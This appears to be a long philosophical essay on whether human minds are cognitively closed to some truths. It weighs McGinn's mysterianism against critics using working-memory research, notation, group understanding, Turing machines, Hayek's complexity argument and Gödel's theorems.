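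A version of Fodor's conclusion holds even without inborn concepts. Every sentence in a language is a finite string of symbols, so in principle someone could list all the sentences, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, can contain all the real numbers (those that can be written as endless decimals). So there are real numbers that no sentence in the language picks out, and truths about each of them that nobody can state in it. This applies to any mind that thinks in finite strings of symbols, including a machine. But these numbers follow no pattern that anyone could describe, and missing them would not stop people from understanding physics or the brain.

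Cantor's result also helps answer an objection to Fodor. Dennett notes that Chomsky and Fodor both celebrate the human ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. He asks why people could not then understand the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. But an infinite collection can leave things out, as the even numbers leave out the odd ones, so even the best statement of the solution in English might not be a good one.

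### Natural selection as an economiser

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that natural selection shaped human minds to solve problems that were matters of life and death for our ancestors. Selection does not favor abilities that bring no benefit, so it would be surprising if people had evolved to be able to answer every question they can ask. Pinker offered this as a reason to think that consciousness and free will might be permanent mysteries. He admitted that the idea would be very hard to prove, though solving one of these problems would refute it.

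The puzzle about Stone Age people and infinity also applies here, because calculus would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce no more than a theory of consciousness would. Boudry similarly argues in The Conversation's *Human intelligence* that human brains did not evolve to discover their own origins, but people discovered them anyway.

In a 2010 paper on Wallace's puzzle, Pinker himself gave a good explanation of how this could happen. He proposed that people reuse abilities that evolved for handling objects and dealing with one another, applying them to abstract subjects by metaphor and combining them in new ways. For example, people speak of prices rising and of one idea supporting another. If he is right, his earlier argument has the same weakness as Wolpert's inference from the needs of foragers.

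### McGinn's analogy and his conjecture

McGinn also argues by analogy from his examples of the rat and the monkey. Human minds are biological products too, and there is no reason to think that they, unlike the minds of rats and monkeys, are open to everything. He says that this shows only that human closure is possible. Demircioğlu, who defends the analogy, compares it with the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways. Such an argument can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously without showing that it is true.

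McGinn went further in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), where he proposed that people can understand something only by identifying its parts and the laws by which they combine. We understand a molecule through its atoms and a sentence through its words. But no law that people can think of seems to explain how neurons, none of which feels anything, could combine to produce a feeling. If McGinn is right about human understanding, consciousness may be a mystery to us because it is not built from parts in this way. He also argued from a picture of the mind as a set of specialised modules, but Pérez finds those arguments inconclusive.

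Quantum mechanics is a good test of the conjecture. Physicists describe two entangled particles with a single joint state, which they cannot work out even from a complete description of each particle on its own. The whole is therefore more than its separate parts combined by a law, yet undergraduates learn the theory. McGinn could reply that they understand the mathematics by combining symbols under rules. But if that counts, any theory people could write down would fit the conjecture, including a theory of consciousness, and the conjecture would no longer give a reason to expect closure anywhere.

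In his undated essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn also describes a much more ordinary kind of closure, which occurs when a sentence or a logical argument becomes too complicated to follow. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical English, but few people understand it at first hearing. Everyone has limits like this, but they are not absolute. With a pencil, anyone can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped.

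### Counting other species

Wolpert argues on statistical grounds that humans very probably lack some of the mental abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and every one of them lacked some of these abilities. We can't assess our own species directly, because we don't know what we might be missing, so he infers our limits from theirs. He calls the argument "admittedly crude" and bases it on Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones.

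The rule treats each species as a random draw from a population in which an unknown share *p* is deficient. Before any data come in, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. If all *n* species examined are deficient, each value of *p* gets a weight of *pⁿ*, which is the chance of that result if *p* is the true share. The probability that the next species is deficient is then the weighted average of *p*:

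∫*pⁿ⁺¹* d*p* ÷ ∫*pⁿ* d*p* = [1 ÷ (*n* + 2)] ÷ [1 ÷ (*n* + 1)] = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

(Both integrals run from 0 to 1.) With 10 species, this gives 11/12, or about 92%. With a billion species, it is almost certain that people are deficient.

But species are not independent observations. Chimpanzees and bonobos share most of their history, so we learn little more from finding that neither can do physics than from finding that one of them can't. If ten species all inherited the deficiency from a single ancestor, they should count as closer to one observation than ten, and for one observation the rule gives 2/3 instead of 11/12. Nobody knows how many independent observations the history of life contains, but there are certainly far fewer than there are species.

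The rule also assumes that people belong to the same population as other species. No other species writes, does long division or has sent one of its members to the Moon, so the rule would make it almost certain that people can't do these things either. But people can, so they are a poor example of a random species for abilities of this kind, and science depends on such abilities.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that people are in a class of their own, so that we can't infer anything about them from other species. If they are, *n* is 0 and the rule gives 1/2. If they are in the same class as other species, the probability is close to 1. The overall probability that people are deficient is then (½ × 1) + (½ × ½), or 75%. If the chance that people are in a class of their own is 90%, the overall probability falls to 55%, barely above the 50% that the rule gives without any evidence.

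Wolpert's way of scoring species also has a problem. He rates other species as deficient because none of them could understand some features of human science. People cannot fail that test, since the science is their own. The test therefore can't show whether people fall short of some higher standard, and no species has been scored against one.

Wolpert also notes that the range of mental abilities found across all species has grown over evolutionary time, and he infers that future organisms will have abilities that no living species has. That may well be true, but a species that lacks an ability can still learn what that ability reveals. People cannot navigate by echoes in the dark as bats do, but around 1940 Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos showed how bats do it, using equipment that detected sounds too high for people to hear.

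### Questions that animals cannot ask

Monkeys can't understand what an electron is, but they don't wonder about it either. Dennett thinks this ruins the comparison with people. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit", he writes, whereas people understand the questions about consciousness quite well. He does not deny that some phenomena might forever defy human understanding, but he thinks McGinn needs an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely cannot understand the answer.

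McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could notice puzzling things in the physical world and sense that they needed explaining, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so physics would always baffle it. The example is coherent, but no known creature has such a mind. McGinn adds that children can often appreciate problems they cannot solve, "at least for a while". Children grow up, though, so their inability is not permanent.

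The philosopher Uriah Kriegel made a stronger objection in 2003, arguing that nobody can fully understand a question without understanding its possible answers. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, explains this with the question "What is John's weight?". Someone who understands it may not know that John weighs 150 pounds, but knows that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. On Kriegel's view, if we fully understand the problem of consciousness, we could understand a solution to it. If we don't, we are in no position to call it a permanent mystery.

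This argument works better for some questions than for others. Anyone who understands Fermat's last theorem also understands the possible answers to whether it is true, "yes" and "no". But someone can ask why it is true without having any of the concepts used in the proof. Children ask why the sky is blue long before they could follow an explanation of how light scatters. The question about consciousness is a "how" or "why" question, so being able to ask it does little to show that we could understand the answer.

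Demircioğlu replies to Dennett and Kriegel mainly by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. Closure is linguistic if a creature cannot grasp something because it cannot understand questions about it. A monkey may be closed to electrons in this way, and people could escape such closure because they have language. Closure is non-linguistic if it has nothing to do with the creature's ability to understand questions. Bevandić's summary of the reply gives the example of an animal that cannot see colour. Language would not help it grasp redness, because the problem is its eyes. If animals can be closed to things in this way, people might be too, however good they are at asking questions.

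The reply shows that Dennett and Kriegel have not ruled out human closure, but its example of a colour-blind animal is weaker than a mysterian needs. The animal lacks an experience, and people can often understand things they haven't experienced. The chemist John Dalton, who was colour-blind, published an early scientific account of the condition in the 1790s, after noticing that other people saw a difference between colours that looked alike to him. He wrongly believed that the cause was a blue tint in the fluid of his eyes. In 1995 researchers tested DNA from his preserved eye and found that he had lacked one of the three pigments that normal colour vision depends on. A colour-blind biologist can understand this explanation as well as anyone else.

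McGinn thinks there is at least one theory that people could not understand because they lack an experience. Demircioğlu reconstructs the argument in *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*. A theory of how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences would have to contain the concept of those experiences, and fully understanding a theory requires grasping all its concepts. But people could grasp that concept only if they could have the experiences themselves, and they cannot. If the argument is sound, "How does a bat's brain produce what the bat feels?" is the kind of example Dennett asked for, because people understand the question but could not understand the answer.

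Dennett says that McGinn merely assumes that people cannot conceive of what bats experience. The dispute is about whether a theory of an experience has to convey what that experience is like. If it does, the theory is closed to anyone who has never had the experience, however intelligent they are. A superhuman machine that had never felt what a bat feels would then understand the theory no better than we do.

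Dennett's point about the monkey also allows that human minds may be closed to some truths. If some truths are so remote from human thought that nobody could even ask about them, we would be in the monkey's position, and like the monkey we would not be baffled. His objection counts against using the monkey comparison alone to call a familiar problem like consciousness a permanent mystery, but it doesn't apply to truths that have never puzzled anybody.

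### Knowing that something is a mystery

Mysterians often say that their view is modest. Boudry (2017) reports in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?* that they accuse optimists of hubris for exempting humans from the limits that apply to every other animal. Critics accuse mysterians of hubris in return, for claiming to know so much about something they say they cannot understand. Someone who declares that consciousness is a permanent mystery with a natural answer claims to know that there is an answer, that it is natural, and that no human will ever be able to form the concepts it requires. Dennett contrasts McGinn with the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that nobody understood quantum mechanics but did not say that nobody ever would.

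Critics also accuse McGinn of setting limits for sciences that he had not examined. Dennett says that McGinn correctly worked out what kind of concepts an explanation of consciousness would need but did not check whether cognitive scientists were already developing them. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, likewise finds that the closure thesis disregards the disciplines it is supposed to set limits for. Boudry and colleagues say that mysterians bear the burden of showing, for each supposed mystery, that no combination of aids to thought would bring people any closer to solving it.

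The best answer to the charge of immodesty is that people can establish a limit by studying the tool rather than the answer. For some two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. These tools can construct only lengths that can be calculated from whole numbers using arithmetic and square roots. Dividing an angle of 60° into three would require a length *x* (the cosine of 20°) that satisfies 8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0, and no solution of this equation can be calculated that way. Wantzel could therefore prove the limit without trying every construction.

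McGinn, a mysterian, tries to do the same for the human mind. He says there are only two ways to find the property of the brain that explains consciousness. One is to look inward, but introspection reveals our experiences and not how they depend on the brain. The other is to study the brain from outside, but the senses represent things in space, and he thinks no spatial property could explain why a brain feels anything. Theories built to explain what we observe of the brain would not help either, because explaining those observations would only require more physical properties. If neither way works, people cannot find the property.

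Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that McGinn's insistence on a natural explanation of consciousness conflicts with his argument, which requires the crucial property of the brain to be non-spatial. Philosophers refuse to call Descartes's theory of the soul natural largely because it explains the mind by something outside space. By that standard, McGinn's hidden property is not natural either, so his argument undermines his claim that there is a natural explanation we cannot grasp. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, add that McGinn's arguments concern whether we can imaginatively understand the explanation, not whether we can represent it.

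Wantzel's geometric proof relied on an exact description of everything a compass and unmarked ruler can do, and nobody has a comparable description of the human mind. The proof also covers only those tools. Archimedes had already shown how to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler that has two marks on it, so anyone who applies this kind of reasoning to the human mind has to say which tools people may use.

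The claim that some truths are closed to us is much easier to defend than the claim that a particular truth is. Suppose there are 100 deep questions, and each has an independent 3% chance of being closed to human minds. The chance that at least one is closed is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. But anyone who picks one of the questions and calls it a permanent mystery has a 97% chance of being wrong. Even at their best, the biological arguments support only the general claim, which is too weak to support the argument about machines.

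McGinn (2021) discusses a similar difficulty in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*. He says people can refer to something, and know that it exists, without being able to form an adequate concept of it. For example, someone can believe of a bat's experience that its character is unknowable to people. He says the familiar mysteries are all like this, since people are already in contact with consciousness, matter and time. There might also be facts that people can neither encounter nor describe in any revealing way, but he grants that nobody could give an example.

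That leaves the familiar mysteries as the only examples anyone can name, and philosophers have chosen wrong examples before. McGinn points to John Locke, who thought in the seventeenth century that people would never have a true science of matter because their ideas of it depended so closely on the senses. McGinn admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong. Locke may have chosen the wrong example and still have been right that there is something people will never understand.

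## Can writing, mathematics and other people take understanding past the limits of one brain?

Psychologists have measured a few limits of the human mind, and some are surprisingly low. Most people can repeat a seven-digit phone number after hearing it once, but not two of them. Wolpert uses our inability to hold more than about seven items in mind at once as an example of how limited human minds are, and notes that simple computers can easily hold more. Yet most of the science people already understand is too much to fit into one mind at once.

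### How much one mind can hold

In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the psychologist George Miller discussed experiments in which people heard a list once and tried to repeat it. They managed about nine binary digits (0s and 1s) or about five short words. Nine binary digits carry nine bits of information, while five words drawn from a list of 1,000 carry about 50. Miller concluded that the limit is a fixed number of "chunks", units that a person has learned to treat as one thing, rather than a fixed amount of information.

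People can fit more into a chunk with practice. Hardly anyone can repeat 101000100111001110 after hearing it once. But three binary digits can be arranged in only eight ways, and someone who has learned to call these 0 to 7 can hear the list as 5 0 4 7 1 6. Miller describes how Sidney Smith drilled himself in codes like this until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without an error. Smith was still remembering no more than a dozen items, but each one stood for several digits.

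Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that the limit is only three to five chunks, and that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate. Cowan thinks people score higher when they have time to rehearse or group the items. One common test prevents this by showing coloured squares for a fraction of a second. The squares reappear after a blank screen, and the viewer says whether a particular one has changed colour.

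Suppose a viewer remembers *k* of the *N* squares and guesses about the rest, answering "changed" in a fraction *g* of those guesses. The viewer then correctly reports a change with probability *H* = *k*/*N* + *g*(1 − *k*/*N*), and correctly reports no change with probability *C* = *k*/*N* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *k*/*N*). Adding the two equations eliminates *g* and gives *H* + *C* = 1 + *k*/*N*, so *k* = *N*(*H* + *C* − 1). A viewer who sees eight squares and is right 75% of the time, both when there is a change and when there isn't, has a capacity of 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 4 squares.

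Psychologists still disagree about how many items working memory can hold. Some tests give six or seven, but all the estimates are small. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared two of the rival tests and suggest that part of the difference comes from what researchers count. People have to remember what to do with the items as well as the items themselves, and this may take up one unit of capacity.

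Understanding usually requires seeing how items are related as well as remembering them. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that as lists got longer, people still remembered the words but lost track of which went where. They increasingly confused the right word with other words on the list, but very rarely with words that weren't on it.

The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many related variables people can handle in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Thirty academics and graduate students, all experienced at reading statistical data, looked at bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics and completed sentences so that they described the graphs correctly. A graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Statisticians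 call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. In a three-way interaction, the strength of that dependence changes with a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing.

Halford's team chose interactions because people have to consider all the variables together, which makes it hard to split the problem into easier ones. In the main comparisons, they kept the number of bars and the amount of wording as equal as they could, so that the harder problems did not simply involve more reading. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

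The researchers concluded that people can process at most about four variables at once. They tested only one kind of task on 30 participants, though these were people who should have been good at it. Halford went much further in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), saying that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it". That doesn't follow from the experiment, which was designed to stop people from breaking a problem into parts. Anyone who can count the corners and edges of a tesseract can do the same for a five-dimensional cube, which has 2⁵ = 32 corners and 32 × 5 ÷ 2 = 80 edges.

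### The same problem on paper

With a pencil, an ordinary person can work out a four-way interaction. The usual method, which MRC CBU's *Interpreting a four-way interaction* sets out for brain researchers, is to take differences between differences. Suppose people rate cakes out of 10, and their ratings depend on whether the cake is fresh or frozen, whether it is carrot or chocolate, whether it has icing, and whether it is summer or winter. This gives 16 average ratings:

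| Season | Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Carrot, iced | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Summer | Chocolate, iced | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Summer | Carrot, plain | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Summer | Chocolate, plain | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Winter | Carrot, iced | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Winter | Chocolate, iced | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Winter | Carrot, plain | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Winter | Chocolate, plain | 6 | 5 | 1 |

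The last column shows how strongly people prefer fresh cake in each case. In summer, this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake by 5 − 2 = 3 with icing and 2 − 1 = 1 without. In winter, it is stronger by 4 − 3 = 1 with icing and 3 − 1 = 2 without. Icing therefore changes the gap between carrot and chocolate by 3 − 1 = 2 in summer and by 1 − 2 = −1 in winter. The difference between the seasons is 2 − (−1) = 3. Since this isn't zero, there is a four-way interaction.

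The calculation takes 15 subtractions, each of which requires thinking about only two numbers. A fifth variable, such as whether the person eating is a child or an adult, would double the number of ratings and raise the number of subtractions to 31. Ten variables would take 1,023 subtractions, and 30 would take more than a billion, which is too many to do without a computer. Writing the calculation down softens the limit that Halford found, because each extra variable roughly doubles the work without making any single step harder.

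Someone who has done this calculation understands a good deal about the data. They can say what each number along the way means. For example, the first 3 means that in summer, with icing, the preference for fresh cake is three points stronger for carrot than for chocolate. They could explain the result to a friend or find a mistake in it, even if they never grasp how all four variables interact at once.

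But working things out on paper takes time. Halford warned that people with too many variables to consider, especially under time pressure, may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Someone who had to approve a fast machine's decisions as it made them might do the same, even if they could have understood each decision with a week to study it.

Better notation can save some of that time by making larger chunks. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electricity and magnetism in 1865 as 20 equations. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside rewrote its core as four equations, partly by using one symbol for all three components of a force. Students now learn those four and can reason about a magnetic field as a single thing.

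Metaphors help people apply what they already understand to something new. Boudry and colleagues point out that people can build one metaphor on another. Newton explained how a planet can orbit the Sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop so fast that it never lands. Two centuries later, Ernest Rutherford used the solar system, by then familiar, as a model of the atom. The model was wrong in important ways, but it gave physicists a starting point that they could correct.

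### The visitors' report

Boudry and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how easily an observer could underestimate what such tools make possible. Extraterrestrial anthropologists visit the Earth about 40,000 years ago to report on what humans might one day understand. The mysterians among them note that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. Space is almost flat under those conditions, so evolution has built flat space into human thinking. The visitors conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes.

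Human biology has changed very little since then, yet physicists understand curved space-time well enough to use it. The visitors may have been right about the brain, since people still find flat space much easier to imagine. But they were wrong to use the brain alone to predict what people would come to understand. In an earlier version of the story in The Conversation, Boudry stresses that humans at the time had no writing, mathematics or instruments to extend their senses. A careful observer would have found no sign that humans would ever develop them.

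The story is an effective reply to anyone who infers a permanent limit directly from the brain's evolution. But Boudry and colleagues chose curved space-time because people did come to understand it. If the visitors had also said that humans would never understand how a brain produces feelings, nobody could yet say they were wrong. And if they had written the same report about chimpanzees, it would have stayed correct for 40,000 years. The thought experiment shows that this kind of prediction can fail, but not how often.

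### Learning to think about quantum mechanics

Curved space-time is related to things people can picture. Boudry and colleagues take quantum mechanics as a harder test, since physicists had an accurate theory long before they had any feel for it. In ordinary life, adding a second way for something to happen can only make it more likely. In quantum mechanics, physicists give each way a number called an amplitude, add the amplitudes, and square the magnitude of the total to get the probability. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel, and a second way can make the event less likely.

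Suppose a photon, a particle of light, can reach a detector by two paths, each with an amplitude of ½. With one path blocked, it arrives with probability (½)² = ¼. With both open, the amplitudes add up to 1 and it always arrives. At a second detector, the amplitudes are ½ and −½. With either path blocked, the photon still arrives a quarter of the time, but with both open the amplitudes add up to 0 and it never arrives. Opening another path has stopped photons from reaching the detector, which would make no sense if they were tennis balls.

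Students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics, and they have to calculate carefully even to get simple results. Boudry and colleagues report that students develop intuitions with experience. An expert can often tell roughly what an answer should be before calculating it, and senses when an answer is wrong. Part of this intuition comes from treating quantum states as waves. For example, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. Ordinary sound has a similar limit, because a very short click has no definite pitch.

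Physicists can use Heisenberg's or Schrödinger's version of quantum mechanics, or one based on Wigner functions, which look much like ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. These versions give them different pictures to think with. Boudry and colleagues add that people once found it just as bizarre as quantum mechanics that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

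It is debatable how much of this counts as understanding. An expert's intuition may be mostly familiarity with the calculations. Physicists still disagree about what the mathematics of quantum mechanics describes. In a 2025 Nature survey of more than 1,100 physicists, only a little over a third favored the most popular interpretation. Boudry and colleagues accept that even experienced physicists may never have a complete intuitive understanding of the theory. They claim only that physicists can keep improving their understanding.

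### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone could explain. He was partly answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up for it. He thinks that claiming they lack something no computer could supply amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

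The first half of this reply relies on work Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He showed that a single machine of this kind, now known as a universal machine, could do the work of any other if someone wrote the other machine's rules on its tape. Unlike an adding machine, which can only add, a universal machine can carry out any procedure that somebody can spell out step by step.

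Boudry and colleagues raise the possibility that other animals are like adding machines while people are like universal computers, which can do any task that doesn't require infinite resources. Deutsch is much more confident that people are universal in this way.

Turing's result guarantees that a person with a pencil, the rules, and unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of any program that a computer can run, including a superhuman one. But a phone might perform ten billion operations in a second, which would take a person more than 300 years at one operation per second. A large language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one short piece of text, often less than a word. At the same rate, a person would need more than 6,000 years to do them by hand.

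Even with all that time, people could follow the steps without understanding them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle illustrated this with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for turning one string of Chinese characters into another. People outside think they are exchanging messages with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Some of Searle's critics reply that the whole system of man, instructions and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man still doesn't. If people ran a superhuman mind by hand, the whole system might likewise understand the mind's theories without any of the people understanding them.

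Any calculation can be broken into steps that combine two things at a time, which is how computer chips work. The intermediate numbers in the cake calculation all meant something to the person doing it, but a number halfway through a language model's calculation may mean nothing to anybody. People then have to look for larger chunks that do make sense, as Heaviside did with Maxwell's equations. Turing's result doesn't guarantee that such chunks exist, or that people could find them.

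Very simple systems can also be universal computers, including some that nobody thinks understand anything. One example is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. In a paper published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that one set of rules of this kind, which fits in a table of eight entries, is universal.

Deutsch accepts that an ordinary laptop is a universal computer but not a universal explainer. He thinks people can also create new explanations, and that this ability has no halfway stage. He compares it with number systems, where a small change made a limited system universal. Tally marks become impractical for large numbers and Roman numerals need more and more symbols, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number.

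This comparison doesn't prove Deutsch's claim. We can prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number because we know exactly what the whole numbers are, but nobody has such a description of all possible explanations. Deutsch is also too quick to bring in the supernatural. Mysterians make a claim about human beings, and the world could be perfectly explicable even if their claim were true.

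### Old abilities and strings of symbols

Wolpert agrees that tools have greatly increased what people can do. He suggests that a feedback loop, in which better technology and better tools for thinking lead to each other, may explain how people got from the savanna to modern science. But he thinks this loop has "inflated" the abilities people already had, and says it is "not clear" that it has given them any wholly new ones. Just as a species can evolve only from what its ancestors left it, human science may always depend on the abilities people had when they began it.

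If Wolpert is right, the visitors' mistake matters less than it seems. People may have come to understand curved space-time because the abilities they already had were enough for it, and those abilities may not be enough for other things. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new ability. Tools have probably added none if we count only broad abilities such as memory and reasoning, but if we classify abilities more narrowly, long division and map reading are both new. Wolpert doesn't say which classification he has in mind, so the history of tools can't settle whether he is right.

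Wolpert also sees the form of mathematics as evidence of a limit. The statement "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and every proof mathematicians write is a finite series of such strings. Sentences in human languages have the same form. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a form of communication that people used around the campfire could also express everything about reality. He compares us to ants that can describe the world only with chemical trails, and might conclude that trails can describe everything because they describe everything an ant knows about.

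Some mathematicians study infinitely long sentences, but Wolpert points out that they write their papers in finite ones. He wonders what mathematics would be like if a proof could be a continuous curve, or an object in several dimensions, instead of a series of sentences.

Finite strings can express more than Wolpert's description suggests. Euclid proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A long enough string can record a piece of music or a photograph in finer detail than any ear or eye can detect. If some part of reality could not be described in symbols, today's computers would face the same limit as people. Wolpert hopes that people might one day build a computer that goes beyond Turing's model, but nobody has done it. He also admits that his essay is a finite string of symbols, so by his own argument it may leave out something that would prove it wrong.

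### Can a group understand something?

Scientists also get past the limits of one brain by dividing up the work. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for all of it from personal knowledge. He thought this meant either that each author knew the result without having most of the evidence for it, or that only the group knew it.

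Boudry and colleagues prefer to say that the group understands, following Dennett, who calls this "distributed comprehension". Dennett thinks people insist that understanding belongs to one person only because they admire the lone genius. But the members of a group can have all the necessary knowledge between them and the group can still fail to understand. If one detective knows that the butler owned the knife and another knows that the knife killed the duke, neither suspects the butler until they talk.

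It seems reasonable to say that a group understands a result if each part has a member who can explain it and at least one member can explain how the parts fit together. That member can treat each part as a chunk. The head of a physics experiment, for example, may not know how the detector's electronics work, but knows what they measure and whom to ask if a reading looks strange. By this standard, a group does not understand a result if a machine supplies a part that no member can explain, even if its members understand the rest.

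Groups of people can also be wrong about how much they understand. In the early 1980s mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The proof ran to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about 100 authors. But one part of it was incomplete, and it was 2004 before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing argument, which took more than 1,000 pages.

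Few people now know the original proof well, and many of those who do are old. Some of them have spent decades writing a shorter, better organised version so that younger mathematicians can learn it while experts are still around to answer questions.

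## Is there a proof that a weaker mind cannot understand a stronger one?

A proof of step 3 would make most of this history irrelevant. Several writers think they can use logic or the theory of computation to prove limits on the human mind, as Wantzel did for compass and ruler. Most of the mathematics they use is sound, but it is difficult to show that it applies to minds.

What a proof has to establish depends on how it defines understanding. Yampolskiy calls a system incomprehensible if it makes even one decision for which nobody can completely understand a fully accurate explanation. Weather forecasting programs already meet that standard, because they do more calculations than anyone could take in, though meteorologists can usually say why a program predicts rain. A proof that superhuman machines are incomprehensible in this sense therefore need not show that they would puzzle us any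 more than a weather forecast does.

Yampolskiy also predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores only rank people against each other. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a score so rare that we would expect nobody among eight billion people to have it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how hard any particular concept is.

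### Can a brain model something more complex than itself?

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), described the mind as an apparatus that classifies events. In his account, two events feel the same to us if the nervous system responds to them in the same way. Lewis (2017), in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, traces Hayek's argument for a limit on what a mind can explain to a 1943 essay, where Hayek claimed that any such apparatus must be more complex than each of the things it classifies. If so, a brain is too simple to classify everything that happens inside it or to fully explain anything more complex than itself.

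A simple machine shows why this is plausible. Suppose it sorts objects by ten yes-or-no features, such as being heavy or magnetic. It needs ten detectors and ten lamps to show the results, so it has more parts than an object has features. To describe itself just as fully, it would need extra lamps to show the state of its detectors and existing lamps, and then more lamps to show the state of the extra ones, and so on.

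A system can contain a complete description of its own design, so Hayek overstated the case when he called the idea of a mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction" (quoted in Man Without Qualities' *but our brain can’t understand the picture*, 2020). For example, programmers can write a short program that prints its own complete text. It uses one passage twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy, so it doesn't need a second copy of itself inside. This doesn't show that a system could also record everything it is doing at each moment, since that record would have to cover the recording itself.

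Hayek's claim is more convincing when applied to a machine far more complex than a brain, because no brain could hold a complete model of it. But a classification doesn't have to capture every detail. A weighbridge, for example, is much simpler than a lorry but can sort lorries into legal and overweight.

According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), Hayek himself thought that people could give an "explanation of the principle" of something complex even where they could not explain the details. In *Degrees of explanation*, Hayek (1967) argued that scientists who study complex phenomena can predict patterns but not specific events. For example, an economy contains millions of brains, so it is far more complex than any one of them, and no economist can predict exactly what coffee will cost next March. But economists understand why a frost in Brazil makes coffee more expensive all over the world.

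Hayek also did not think people's classifications were fixed. When their predictions fail, people break up the old classes and form new ones. Chemists, for example, distinguish substances that look, smell and feel identical by how they react with other substances.

Yampolskiy makes a similar argument by counting. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have many more, so a person cannot have a separate state of mind for every state of the larger one. The counting is correct, but understanding something does not require a separate state of mind for each of its states. A car's mileage counter with six wheels can show a million numbers, and a child can understand it by seeing that each wheel moves on by one when the wheel to its right completes a turn.

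Some things have no simple rule behind them. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. By the same count, fewer than one string in 1,000 can be made more than ten digits shorter. Yampolskiy infers that some of a machine's decisions will have no accurate explanation shorter than a full account of the machine and its data. But strings that nobody can shorten look like records of coin tosses, and a machine that plays chess or forecasts the weather well must be using regularities in its subject, so its behaviour can't be entirely random. Counting strings doesn't show whether people could recognise those regularities.

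### Gödel's theorems

Man Without Qualities adds that Hayek saw his limit as a general case of a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, precise enough for a computer to check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In its modern form, Gödel's result is that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. He also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

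Gödel constructed a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "This statement has no proof in system T". If T proved it, the statement would be false. So if T proves only truths, it cannot prove the statement, and the statement is therefore true.

Mathematicians can add the unprovable statement to T as a new axiom. This produces a stronger system, T′, but T′ has an unprovable statement of its own, and so does every later system built this way. Wolpert imagines aliens who reason in the stronger systems and look down on us. He argues that the higher systems would contain proofs we could never reproduce, however we reorganised our brains or added to them.

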